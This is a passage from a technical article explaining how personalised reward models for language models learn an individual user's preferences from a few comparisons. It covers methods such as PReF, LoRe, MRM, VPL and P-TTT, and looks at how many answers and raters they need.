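| Assumed to be nearly perfect, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

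When the second version started without the assumption of perfect planning, it earned only about 3% of the maximum, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests it would. Both learned models did at least as well as the models with fixed assumptions that used the same kind of network.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the harm from the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. The table supports this for people who make no random errors, for whom exact planning earned 96%. For the others, exact planning with the wrong assumption did far worse than learning. The larger obstacle for a personal model is the amount of data it needs. No user will supply 7,000 examples, each showing what they would do from every square of a grid, so a system would have to learn common biases from many people and fit only a few numbers to each person.

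### Which extra evidence helps?

Tasks with a known reward help most, because they fix both the scale and the sign of β. If the tenth person in the chatbot example picks the higher-scoring path on 18 of 20 calibration questions, she is evidently neither careless nor confused about the instructions, and the system should treat her votes for long answers as a preference. Someone set on deceiving the system could still pass the test and lie afterwards. The method also assumes that people who are reliable on one task will be reliable on another, which the earlier evidence left in doubt. And it requires people to adopt a goal that isn't their own, which Ghosal and colleagues note may be difficult outside simple settings. They suggest that a system could instead average over plausible reward functions. The scale of β would then come from the designer's assumption about how large rewards usually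 are.

Repeating a question shows whether a person's answer is stable, without comparing it to anyone else's. This can show that someone who consistently disagrees with others isn't clicking at random. But it can't separate β from the strength of the preference. Someone who picks A 88% of the time will give the same answer twice in 79% of cases, whether β is 1 and the preference strength is 2 or β is 2 and the strength is 1. Repetition also can't distinguish a consistent bias from a preference, because a biased person gives the same wrong answer each time.

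Collecting several types of feedback from a person reveals the ratios between her βs. If the product of β and the reward difference is 2 when she compares two paths and 1 when she demonstrates the choice between them, her β for comparisons is twice her β for demonstrations. The data would fit equally well if both βs were doubled and the rewards halved. Using several types can also expose a bias that affects only one of them. A short-sighted person might steer towards a small nearby reward but choose the better route when shown two complete ones. The system can detect from this conflict that something is wrong, but the designer still has to decide which answer to believe.

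The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, explains response times as well as choices. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Caution raises the threshold, and a larger difference in reward makes the evidence build up faster. Suppose two people both pick A 88% of the time, but the second has twice the threshold and gathers evidence half as fast. The model predicts that the second person will take four times as long on average. Response times and choices together can thus separate a person's caution from how fast they gather evidence, which choices alone can't do.

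However, that speed is the product of the difference in reward between the options and the rate at which the person turns that difference into evidence. Slow evidence may mean that the person hardly cares, or that they care a great deal but find the options hard to judge. Researchers can use response times to compare the strength of two people's preferences only if both people turn a given difference in reward into evidence at the same rate. With chatbot answers, the system would also have to subtract the time each person spends reading.

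## How can one person's preferences be learned from a few answers?

A reward model fitted only to one user's comparisons would need far more answers than most users will give. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) put the usual requirement at thousands of comparisons.

To learn a new user's preferences from a few answers, researchers first use many raters' answers to learn which qualities people disagree about. They then estimate only where the new user stands on those qualities. MIND MELD applied the same approach to steering errors.

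### Reward features and user weights

In the simplest version, a network gives every answer y to a prompt x a short list of scores, φ(x, y), known as reward features. An answer has the same scores for everyone. Each user h has a list of user weights, w_h, which express how much that user values each feature. The user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

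Suppose the two features are length and formality, and an answer scores 2 and −1 on them. Its reward is 2 for a user with weights (1, 0), who likes long answers and doesn't care about formality. For a user with weights (−1, −1.5), who dislikes both, the reward is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a user picks A over B as σ(w_h · (φ(A) − φ(B))).

Three groups published this model at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues call it the reward-feature model (RFM), and Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds a restriction on the weights. All three assume that people judge answers by the same features and differ only in how much, and in which direction, each feature counts. The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the final sum has to be simple.

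### Learning the features

Training needs the extra column described earlier, which records who gave each answer. The system looks for the features and weights that make all the raters' choices most probable, by minimising the average of

−log σ(w_h · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))).

This is the standard loss for a reward model, except that the weights belong to the rater who made the choice. Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of a language model with one output per feature and train the whole network together with the raters' weights. The simplest variant of LoRe keeps an existing reward model fixed and trains only a small layer on top of it. Bose and colleagues average the loss over each rater's answers before adding the raters' losses together, so a rater with 500 answers counts no more than one with 50.

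Learning features and weights together is unstable, because each is useful only when the other is roughly right. If every rater's weight on a feature is close to zero, changing the feature hardly affects the predictions, so training does little to improve it. PReF therefore starts with a rough solution, which it finds by putting the answers in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair, then applying singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by multiplying shorter lists of numbers.

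For example, suppose four raters judge the same four pairs of answers. Raters 1 and 2 pick the first answer in pairs 1 and 2 and the second answer in pairs 3 and 4, and raters 3 and 4 do the opposite. If 1 stands for picking the first answer and −1 for picking the second, we can give the four raters the numbers 1, 1, −1 and −1, give the four pairs the same numbers, and get each choice by multiplying the rater's number by the pair's number. These eight numbers reproduce all sixteen choices. If the first answer is the longer one in pairs 1 and 2 and the shorter one in pairs 3 and 4, a pair's number shows which answer is longer, and a rater's number shows whether that rater prefers longer answers.

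Real tables are noisy and mostly empty, so PReF uses the result only as a starting point. It then improves the fit by minimising the loss above, with a penalty on large user weights. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with and without each of these, and found that leaving out either the starting point or the penalty made the results vary more between training runs.

The penalty is needed partly because many combinations of features and weights give identical predictions. The predictions stay the same if we double every feature and halve every weight, or if we replace length and formality with their sum and difference and adjust the weights to match. In the second case, the user with weights (−1, −1.5) would have weights (−1.25, 0.25) and the same rewards. A learned feature therefore may not match any quality that people have a name for. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for names by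 rearranging PReF's features into independent directions and showing GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resembled traits the researchers had given their simulated users.

The designer also has to choose the number of features. A model with too few can't represent some differences between people, but Barreto and colleagues warn that one with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, which doesn't help predict a new user's preferences. On PRISM, with 40 answers from each new user, PReF gained little from having more than six features. In tests with Barreto and colleagues' simulated users, who each had 13 likes or dislikes, RFM performed best on varied populations when it learned at least 32 features.

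PReF's table works only if several raters judge the same pair. Such overlap is rare, and PRISM has none, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate users and provide 50 opinions per prompt. In principle, raters who never see the same pair can still help train the same feature, because the network computes it from the text. But it is then harder to tell whether two raters chose differently because their tastes differ or because they saw different answers.

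### Why the training data must identify the raters

It would be simpler to take an ordinary reward model, trained on pooled answers, and adjust only its last layer for each user. Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten answers from each of 500 simulated users. The adjusted model predicted the users' other choices no better than the unadjusted one. RFM, which had learned its features from answers labeled by rater, predicted about 70% of those choices correctly.

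Pooling raters' answers can hide their individual preferences. Suppose half the raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time and the other half pick the shorter one 90% of the time. In the pooled data, length doesn't predict which answer is chosen. For two answers that differ only in length, a shared model can do no better than predict 50%, with an average loss of 0.69, whether or not it measures length. A model that also takes the rater's identity as input can use length by weighting it in opposite directions for the two groups, which reduces the loss to 0.33.

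Features learned without rater identities may capture some of how people differ, although Barreto and colleagues conclude that they can't. LoRe can build its features from an existing reward model's summary of each response, and that model was trained on pooled data. The summary still contains information about length and tone, but it is spread over many values, and ten answers from a user are far too few to show which values matter to them. Data from identified raters narrows the search to a few combinations of values on which people are known to differ.

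### Fitting a new user's weights

After training, the features stay fixed, so only the new user's weights are unknown. Ordinary logistic regression can find these weights without getting stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

Suppose a new user compares four pairs of answers, and the system knows each answer's scores for length and formality. It picks the weights that make her choices most probable, with a penalty of ½(w₁² + w₂²) for large weights. For each choice, the table shows how the chosen answer differed from the rejected one and the best weights after that choice.

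| Choice | Difference in length | Difference in formality | Weight on length | Weight on formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −0.36 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.76 |
| 4 | −2 | +1 | −0.77 | −0.65 |

With this penalty, the best weights are the sum of (1 − p) × (difference) over all her choices, where p is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice she made. After her first choice, p is 0.74, which gives a weight of (1 − 0.74) × (−2) = −0.52. Choices that the model already predicts with p near 1 add little to the sum.

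Before the second choice, the system gives her only a 37% chance of picking the longer, less formal answer. When she picks it, the system infers that she dislikes formality and lowers its estimate of how much she dislikes length. After four choices, it predicts a 94% chance that she would pick an answer that is 2 points shorter and 2 points less formal. For an answer that is 1 point shorter but 1 point more formal, it predicts 53%, because it has learned little about how she trades length against formality.

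Weights of −1 and −1 predict all four choices correctly, and doubling them always improves the fit, so without the penalty the weights would grow without limit. The penalty pulls them towards zero, which amounts to assuming that a new user is indifferent to everything until her answers suggest otherwise.

The size of a user's weights reflects both how strongly she feels and how reliable she is. LoRe fixes their total size by requiring each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. The model must then include a separate feature that rewards short answers to represent a user who dislikes long ones, and it can make weaker predictions for an unreliable user only by splitting her weight between opposing features.

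This restriction limits what LoRe can express but protects against overfitting. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, tested both approaches on simulated users with very diverse tastes. PReF predicted 94% of choices by the users it had trained on but only 81% by new users. LoRe predicted 89% for both groups.

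Once the system has a user's weights, it can personalise answers without retraining the language model. The simplest way is to generate several answers and show the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 answers per prompt. They also note that a developer could add hand-made features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. Giving those features the same weight for every user would be one way to build the shared part that Gârbacea wants every personal model to keep.

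### Starting from a typical user

Most new users are not indifferent to everything, so the average person's tastes are a better starting point than zero. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called MRM, which keeps the weighted sum but trains the starting weights so that small adjustments can make them suit as many people as possible.

MRM uses a technique called meta-learning, in which training imitates adapting to a new user. During training, MRM adjusts the starting weights using a tenth of one rater's answers and tests the adjusted weights on the rest of that rater's answers. It then changes both the starting weights and the features so that the same adjustment would have worked better.

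Suppose the starting weights are 0.6 for length and −0.2 for formality, and the user from the table first chooses an answer that is 2 points shorter. The starting weights gave this choice a probability of 23%. One adjustment with a step size of 0.5 changes her weight on length to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.77 × 2 = −0.17. Her weight on formality stays at −0.2, which already correctly predicts that she prefers informal answers. For a user who prefers formal answers, this weight would start with the wrong sign, and the user's choices would have to correct it.

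To avoid serving only typical people, MRM gives more weight in training to raters whose choices it predicts badly. With Cai and colleagues' settings, a rater whose loss is 0.5 above the middle of the group gets a weight of 73%, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 27%. The reweighting helped very little among new PRISM users, where accuracy for the worst-served tenth was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. Both figures are worse than guessing, but bad luck explains part of this, because each person had only a few test conversations and the researchers chose the worst-served tenth after seeing the results.

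It is also unclear how much of MRM's performance comes from fitting individuals. Cai and colleagues found that two features were enough, and only slightly better than one. The one-feature version is close to a shared model, because everyone with a positive weight ranks the answers in the same order.

### An ideal point for each user

A positive weight on length means that longer is always better, but many people want a certain length and dislike answers that are shorter or longer. *PAL* (2024) gives each user an ideal point in a space where similar answers lie close together, and predicts that the user will pick the answer closer to that point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces the idea to political science and psychometrics, where researchers have long used ideal points to describe people who differ along a few dimensions.

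To estimate a user's ideal point from a few answers, PAL learns several prototype points from all the raters and describes each user as a mixture of them. If the prototypes are at 100 and 500 words, a user whose ideal length is 300 words is an equal mixture of the two. She prefers a 200-word response to a 600-word one because it is 100 words from her ideal rather than 300.

A linear model can make the same predictions as this one if the square of the length is also a feature. If x is the length in hundreds of words, the closeness score is −(x − 3)² = 6x − x² − 9, and the 9 cancels when the system compares two answers. That leaves a linear model with the features x and x² and the weights 6 and −1. PAL differs in assuming that interest falls at the same rate for everyone as answers move away from their ideal, and that each person's ideal lies somewhere among the prototypes.

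PAL did much worse than PReF in Shenfeld and colleagues' test on simulated users, but slightly better than LoRe in Lee and colleagues' test on PRISM's real users.

### Inferring the user with a network

The methods described so far run a small optimisation for each new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which instead trains a second network, the encoder, to estimate a person's preferences from a set of their comparisons. The encoder represents these preferences as several hidden numbers, together called z. For each number it returns a bell curve, whose centre is the best guess and whose width shows the uncertainty. The reward model takes z as an input alongside the behaviour or answer it is scoring.

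In training, the system draws values of z from these curves and checks how well the reward model predicts that person's choices with them. A penalty keeps the curves close to a standard curve unless the answers justify moving them. No part of the model has to be a weighted sum, so a change in z can alter the whole reward function. VPL assumes only that a few hidden numbers describe how people differ, and that the encoder was trained on enough similar people to infer a person's numbers from their answers.

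That last assumption is also its main weakness, because an encoder uses extra answers only as well as it has learned to, whereas logistic regression makes use of every one. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, VPL matched PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten. Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that when each user gives few answers, the penalty can lead the encoder to ignore them and return nearly the same curve for everyone.

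Poddar and colleagues also had the scale problem from the previous section. One user's rewards could be many times larger than another's, which disrupted training when one agent learned to serve all users. They solved this by scoring behaviour so that every user's rewards stay within the same bounds, though these scores don't show which users care more.

Lee and colleagues combine an encoder with the linear model in a method called variational reward factorisation (VRF). Each of the user's answers produces a bell curve, and curves with lower variance count for more. If one answer puts the user at 1 on some scale with a variance of 1, and another puts her at 3 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.4, with a variance of 0.8.

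Each reward feature has a position in the same space as the user, and features closer to her get more weight. If she is at 1.4 and two features are at 0 and 2, all with equal spreads, the squared distances are 1.96 and 0.36. VRF converts these distances to weights using the same exponential rule as the Boltzmann-rational model of people, which gives 17% and 83% with a temperature of 1.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the features that matter to the user disagree. It divides the predicted difference in reward by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² measures that disagreement. If answer A scores 2 higher on the feature with 83% of the weight and answer B scores 1 higher on the other, the ordinary prediction is that the user picks A 82% of the time, while VRF predicts 77%.

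The correction never changes which answer the system expects her to pick, so its direct benefit is more accurate probabilities. On PRISM, VRF's predictions were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for a shared model. On a data set of summaries with 150 training answers per user, there was no improvement. Oddly, if all the features have the same spread, uncertainty about the user has no effect on her weights, so someone with one answer can get weights as lopsided as those of someone with fifty.

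Lee and colleagues stress that VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to estimate a user's weights, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds. The difference could matter to a company updating weights for millions of users, but a person answering questions wouldn't notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

### Language models that read past choices

A language model can also read a user's past choices directly and judge new answers as that user would. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train such a model in *P-GenRM*. Given a new prompt and a sample of the user's earlier choices, it writes a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria that suit the situation, then scores the candidate answers.

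For a user who is driving, P-GenRM might give brevity a weight of 70% and warmth a weight of 30%. An answer that scores 9 for brevity and 4 for warmth then gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5. This is still a weighted sum, but the model writes new features and weights for each prompt. P-GenRM therefore depends on people's tastes being describable in words, but it doesn't require the same few qualities to matter to everyone or in every situation.

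The model first learned from evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. It then trained by reinforcement learning, where the reward was 1 point for scoring the user's real choice higher and up to half a point for covering preferences that the user had stated or another model had written for the user. Finally, it trained on difficult pairs.

A description based on a few choices can easily be wrong, so P-GenRM can write several and average the resulting scores. It also groups users into 50 clusters and can add scores based on the choices of similar users. On PRISM, it predicted 65.3% of choices with one score based on the user's own choices. Combining sixteen such scores with eight based on similar users raised this to 68.1%. Using only eight scores based on similar users gave 57.7%, so similar users' choices were useful only as a supplement to the user's own.

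Increasing the number of similar users from eight to sixteen reduced accuracy to 64.6%. The formula gives these users' average the same total weight however many there are, so accuracy probably fell because the additional users were less similar. The best setting also requires the model to write 24 evaluations for every answer it scores, whereas a linear model only computes a short sum.

Models that read a user's past choices may not even use the information about which options the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small language models to predict a user's choice from earlier comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in those comparisons to describe a user with the opposite tastes, but 86% of the predictions that had been right stayed the same.

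The models did use the earlier comparisons. In one data set, adding them raised one model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as identifying users by their earlier questions. Barreto and colleagues had found a related failure in two much larger models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did no better than chance at predicting simulated users' choices from ten examples.

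P-GenRM may avoid the problem because it has to write out what the user's choices mean before it uses them. Swapping the labels on those choices would test this. If the written criteria didn't also reverse, they would be coming from something other than her preferences.

### Writing the choices into the model

Wang and colleagues' own solution, P-TTT, uses test-time training, which means changing some of a model's internal weights while it is in use. For each past comparison, it makes the change

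W ← W + η·v·(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

W is a table of weights inside the language model, with a separate copy for each user. The lists k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, η is the step size, and v is a learned direction linked to higher rewards. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of a single layer, these changes raise a new answer's score if its summary resembles those of answers the user chose, and lower it if the summary resembles those of answers they rejected.

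The four choices in the earlier table show how this differs from logistic regression. If the summary contained only length and formality, P-TTT would add up the differences, giving −4 for length and −2 for formality, whereas logistic regression gave −0.77 and −0.65. P-TTT puts relatively more weight on length because it counts every choice in full, including those that earlier choices had already made predictable. It would score both options in the second pair equally, since −4 × 1 + (−2) × (−2) = 0, even though the user has already chosen between them. A real summary contains far more numbers, and training shapes it to suit this rule, so the disadvantage is probably smaller in practice.

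In return, the labels always affect W. Swapping them reverses every change to it, and in the experiments this changed 78% of the correct predictions, compared with 14% for models that read the comparisons. The ideal figure is below 100%, because even people with opposite tastes prefer some of the same answers. Wang and colleagues argue that short lists of user weights or hidden numbers lose detail about what a person likes. P-TTT keeps more of that detail and assumes only that users will like answers similar to those they have liked before. The tests used simulated users, whose choices follow fixed rules more closely than real people's do.

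### Tastes outside the learned features

A linear model can represent a new user only if her tastes are a combination of its features. Suppose a user always picks the funnier answer and no feature measures humour. If the funnier answer is also the less formal one in 80% of the pairs she sees, the system will infer that she dislikes formality. It will then give her informal answers even when they aren't funny. If humour is unrelated to length or formality, her choices will look random and her weights will stay near zero. Collecting more of her choices can't fix either mistake.

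A feature can also be missing because the training raters agreed too much. If they all liked answers that were accurate and short, the network could measure both qualities with a single score. A personal model could then favor or disfavor the two only together, so it couldn't fit a new user who wants accurate, detailed answers. Unusual taste can therefore still look like error in personal models when it was rare or absent among the training raters.

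The methods fail such users in different ways, as the table shows.

| Method | What it estimates for each user | Likely result for a user unlike the training raters |
|---|---|---|
| RFM and PReF | Weights of any size and sign | Small weights, or weights on features that happen to go with her taste |
| LoRe | Weights that are never negative and add up to 1 | A mixture of existing tastes, even if none fits |
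| MRM | Weights a small step from a shared start | Treatment close to a typical user's |
| PAL | A mixture of prototype points | The nearest mixture available |
| VPL | A few hidden numbers | Hard to predict, because the encoder has seen no one like her |
| VRF | A position among the features | The nearest feature, possibly with high confidence |
| P-GenRM | Written criteria for each prompt | A good fit, if the model notices the taste and can describe it |
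| P-TTT | Changes to the model's internal weights | Little change from the shared model for answers unlike those she has judged |

VRF's result is surprising for a method designed to express uncertainty. Its feature weights depend only on how much closer one feature is to the user than another. If the features were at 0 and 2, a user at 10 would have almost all her weight on the feature at 2. Because only one feature would then matter, VRF would not lower its confidence. Training discourages the encoder from placing anyone so far out, but the encoder then places an unusual user among users she doesn't resemble.

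Most experiments provide little evidence about these users. Barreto and colleagues, for example, tested RFM on new people whose tastes were new combinations of the same 13 likes and dislikes. In a harder test, Shenfeld and colleagues learned PReF's features from simulated users, each with two of a small set of traits, and used those features to personalise answers for 28 volunteers. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's usual ones about two-thirds of the time. Features learned from simulated users can therefore be useful to real people on average, but that average may include volunteers whose tastes the features missed.

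A system could look for such people by holding back some of a user's answers and checking whether her fitted weights predict them. If they don't, she may be answering carelessly or the features may be missing something. Repeating a few questions would help distinguish these cases, because stable answers that the features can't predict probably reflect something the features don't measure. The system could use the shared model for her in the meantime, but to model her preferences well, the developer would have to retrain the features on a wider range of raters. Barreto and colleagues' error bound also supports adding raters, because with a fixed number of raters it never falls to zero, however many answers each gives.

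## How many answers does each person have to give?

A developer only has to collect raters' answers once to train the common part of a personal model, but every new user has to give some answers of their own.

Training the common part takes far more answers than fitting the model to a new user. In the default experiment by Barreto and colleagues, 60 simulated raters gave about 3,200 answers each, or 192,000 in total, and each new user gave 30. Shenfeld and colleagues used about 110,000 simulated judgements for their version of PRISM, including some they set aside for testing. A developer can get training answers from paid or simulated raters, but a new user's answers have to come from that user.

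### Why more weights take more answers

In a linear model, one answer tells the system only about one combination of the user's weights, so the number of answers needed grows with the number of weights. Take a user who picks the answer she prefers 80% of the time in a typical pair, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. Suppose the system fits d weights to n of her answers and then has to predict her choices on similar pairs. Its typical error in the reward difference is roughly

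√(d / (0.16·n)),

where 0.16 is 80% × 20%. With one weight and 20 answers, the error is 0.56, the same as in the earlier example of calibrating β from twenty answers. Six weights take 120 answers to reach the same precision.

The table uses this formula to estimate how often the fitted weights would favour the answer she really prefers.

| Weights to fit | After 10 answers | After 20 answers | After 40 answers |
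|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 6 | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| 13 | 69% | 75% | 83% |

The formula is accurate only when there are many answers per weight, so the figures for 13 weights are rough. It also assumes the system starts with no information about her tastes. A system that starts from a typical user's weights, as MRM does, needs fewer answers from people who are close to typical. Since she picks her preferred answer only 80% of the time, even perfect weights would predict only 80% of her choices.

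Extra weights take more answers to estimate, which may help explain why Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from giving PReF more than six features when they had 40 answers per user. With six features, that is about seven answers per weight. Beyond about six, further features also explained little more of the variation in the raters' choices. A developer could therefore choose the number of features from the training data, before asking new users anything. Cai and colleagues, who found two features enough, had only about three conversations from each new PRISM user.

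RFM seems to be an exception to this pattern, because it did best with at least 32 features even though each user gave only 30 answers. But its simulated users differed in only 13 likes and dislikes, so many of the learned features probably overlapped. These users also never made mistakes, so each answer was more informative than a real person's would be.

When people make mistakes, a system needs more answers from them. If all 8,192 combinations of likes and dislikes are equally common, a system needs at least 13 yes-or-no answers to tell them apart, even if every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. An answer from someone who is wrong 20% of the time carries at most 28% as much information as one from someone who is never wrong, which raises the minimum to 47. Predicting most of a user's choices takes fewer answers than identifying their exact combination, but mistakes increase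 that number too.

### What the experiments found

The published results use three measures, and percentages on different measures can't be compared. Accuracy is the share of a user's choices that the model predicts correctly. AUC-ROC is the chance that the model predicts the first answer more strongly for a pair where the user chose it than for a pair where the user chose the second answer. Guessing gives 50% on both. A win rate is how often a user, real or simulated, prefers the personalised answer to an ordinary one.

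| Method | New users | Measure | Result by number of answers from each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 500 simulated | Accuracy | 1: 55%; 3: 57%; 5: 59%; 10: 71%; 30: 77%; 90: 79% |
| P-GenRM | 131 real | Accuracy | 1: 60%; 2: 65%; 3: 73%; 4: 73% |
| MRM | About 640 real (PRISM) | Accuracy | About three conversations: 65% |
| MRM | 20 real (Reddit summaries) | Accuracy | 50: 70% |
| PReF | Simulated, two traits each | AUC-ROC | 5: 77%; 10: 83%; 20: 85% |
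| VPL | Same as above | AUC-ROC | 5: 78%; 10: 80%; 20: 80% |
| PAL | Same as above | AUC-ROC | 5: 56%; 10: 59%; 20: 61% |
| PReF | Simulated from PRISM profiles | Win rate | 5: 77%; 10: 80% |
| PReF | 28 real | Win rate | 15: 67% |

(For the comparison of PReF, VPL and PAL, the text of the paper by Shenfeld and colleagues describes the figures as AUC-ROC, but the caption of the table calls them win rates.)

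Even within one measure, the numbers depend on the users and the questions. P-GenRM reached 73% after three answers and RFM reached 71% after about ten, but the two methods were predicting different people's choices about different text, so these results don't show that P-GenRM is more efficient.

RFM did little better than guessing after one answer, and its accuracy rose most between five and ten answers. Barreto and colleagues attribute the slow start to the many combinations of likes and dislikes that can explain a handful of choices. A shared model, which needs no answers from the new user, predicted 63% of the same users' choices. The shared model would therefore have worked better for someone who had given only five answers.

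With only one or two answers from a user, P-GenRM also did no better than a shared model trained on the same kind of data, which predicted 67% of choices. P-GenRM passed that with the third answer, and a fourth made no measurable difference. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the improvement may not come exactly at the third answer. Zhang and colleagues reason that one choice may be a one-off and two are too few to form a pattern, but three are enough to check whether a user is consistent. That may be part of the explanation, but three choices reveal very little about a person. Most of what P-GenRM predicts about a user probably comes from other people's data and from a language model's general knowledge of which tastes go together.

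A system could avoid the early losses by using the shared model until it has enough answers from the user, or by starting from typical weights.

PReF outperformed VPL only after the first five answers. Barreto and colleagues similarly found that with two to eight answers per user, VPL and the linear model RFM both predicted about 61.5% of choices correctly. Their test was easier in one respect, because all four simulated users had been among the training raters.

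Cai and colleagues varied the number of answers from real people who were not in the training data. Every method became steadily more accurate with more answers. MRM was the most accurate throughout, most clearly with very few answers, while LoRe improved noticeably only with more.

Personal models gained much less on the Reddit data, which record which of two summaries of a post each person preferred, than in simulations. After 50 answers from each new person, MRM predicted 69.6% of choices correctly, compared with 67.8% for a shared model. After 50 answers from each simulated user, RFM was about 15 percentage points ahead of its shared model, partly because Barreto and colleagues built their simulated users to disagree about many features and to follow fixed rules. Real people agree with each other more and make mistakes, so simulations probably understate how many answers a real user would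 have to give before a personal model helps.

### A separate model for each person

A model needs many more answers from each person if no part of it is learned from other people. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each simulated user, starting from the same small language model that PReF used. With 5 to 40 answers, they got the best results by training only the layer that produces the score and leaving the language model unchanged. With more than 100, slowly training the whole network worked better.

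The separate models needed over 500 comparisons from a user to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF. This is fewer than the thousands of comparisons usually quoted for a reward model, perhaps because each model had to learn only two traits of its simulated user.

A compromise is to let new users' answers change part of the network as well as the users' weights. Barreto and colleagues tried this with small extra networks on top of a fixed language model. With 100 answers from each of 500 new users, these networks correctly predicted 56% to 57% of choices, compared with 63% for the shared model. RFM, which keeps everything but the weights fixed, did much better with ten answers from each user.

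### How many raters?

A developer with a budget for 1,000 rater answers could ask ten people for 100 each or 1,000 people for one each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that shows how this choice affects the reliability of the result. It limits how far a model's average loss on the raters' answers can be from its average loss on the whole population of users:

bound = (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))], with g = ln(2/δ).

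Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of answers from each. The loss is scaled from 0 to 1. W is the variance of the loss among one rater's answers, averaged over raters, and B is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of answers per rater, n, divides only W. More answers from the same people reduce the uncertainty about how well the model suits them, but do not change B. Only more raters can reduce B's effect. Suppose δ is 0.05 and both variances are 0.02.

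| Raters | Answers from each | Bound | Bound if each rater gave unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

With ten raters, the bound hardly changes however many more questions they answer. The extra answers show precisely how well the model fits those ten people, but an eleventh may be quite different. Collecting 1,000 answers from 1,000 people instead of from ten makes the bound about 16 times smaller.

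These figures apply to a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Training instead picks the best of many candidates, some of which will look good by luck. A second bound from Barreto and colleagues accounts for this by limiting how much worse the chosen model can be than the best candidate. With a million candidates and the same variances, the limit is 0.09 for 1,000 raters and 0.33 for 100. For ten raters it is above 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. A real neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so the formulas are more useful for comparing ways to collect data than for predicting the actual error, which is usually much smaller than a worst-case bound.

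The experiments suggest the same, though none tests the trade-off directly. When Barreto and colleagues increased the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100, RFM's accuracy for new users rose, even though its errors on the training raters tended to increase. The number of answers per rater stayed about the same, so adding raters also increased the total amount of data.

Cai and colleagues did the opposite with the Reddit data, keeping 20 training raters and raising the number of answers per rater from 100 to 150. MRM's accuracy for new people rose from 69.6% to 69.8%. That fits the bound, but it could also mean MRM was already close to the best accuracy possible on these data.

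### Why one answer per rater is too few

The bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different rater, but a developer can't learn a personal model from one answer per rater. The bound measures how well the data can test a model, and the developer also has to find a good model to test.

In the earlier example, raters follow their own preference 90% of the time, and half of them prefer longer answers while the other half prefer shorter ones. If each rater judges only one pair, the votes look as if nobody cared about length. Judging a second such pair reveals a lasting difference between people, because 82% of raters will choose the longer answer both times or the shorter one both times, compared with 50% if they didn't care about length.

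The same problem affects the training of features. With only one answer from a rater, the system can make almost any feature fit that answer by adjusting the rater's weight, so a feature that measures length looks no better than one that counts commas. With more answers, the weights that fit some of a rater's choices must also predict the others, and they can do so only if the features are useful.

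Learning a rater's weights takes about as many answers as learning a new user's. Barreto and colleagues show that their bound can cover this case if fitting the weights counts as part of the model. The n in the formula then includes only the answers that the fitted model has to predict. If each rater gives ten answers for fitting and one for testing, 1,000 answers are enough for about 90 raters, and the first bound is 0.07. That is four times the bound for 1,000 raters with one answer each, but a quarter of the bound for ten raters with 100 each.

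### Which raters?

Having many raters isn't enough, because a thousand people with the same tastes reveal no more features than one person. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out how raters have to differ for a linear personal model to learn efficiently.

In Kang's setting, a system serves a fixed set of users and learns from their choices as it goes. Its regret in each round is the reward a user would lose by getting the answer the system ranks first instead of the one that is actually best for that user. Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the users' weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change which answer is best. This holds even if the system doesn't deliberately explore. If the weights don't cover all those directions, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number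 of rounds.

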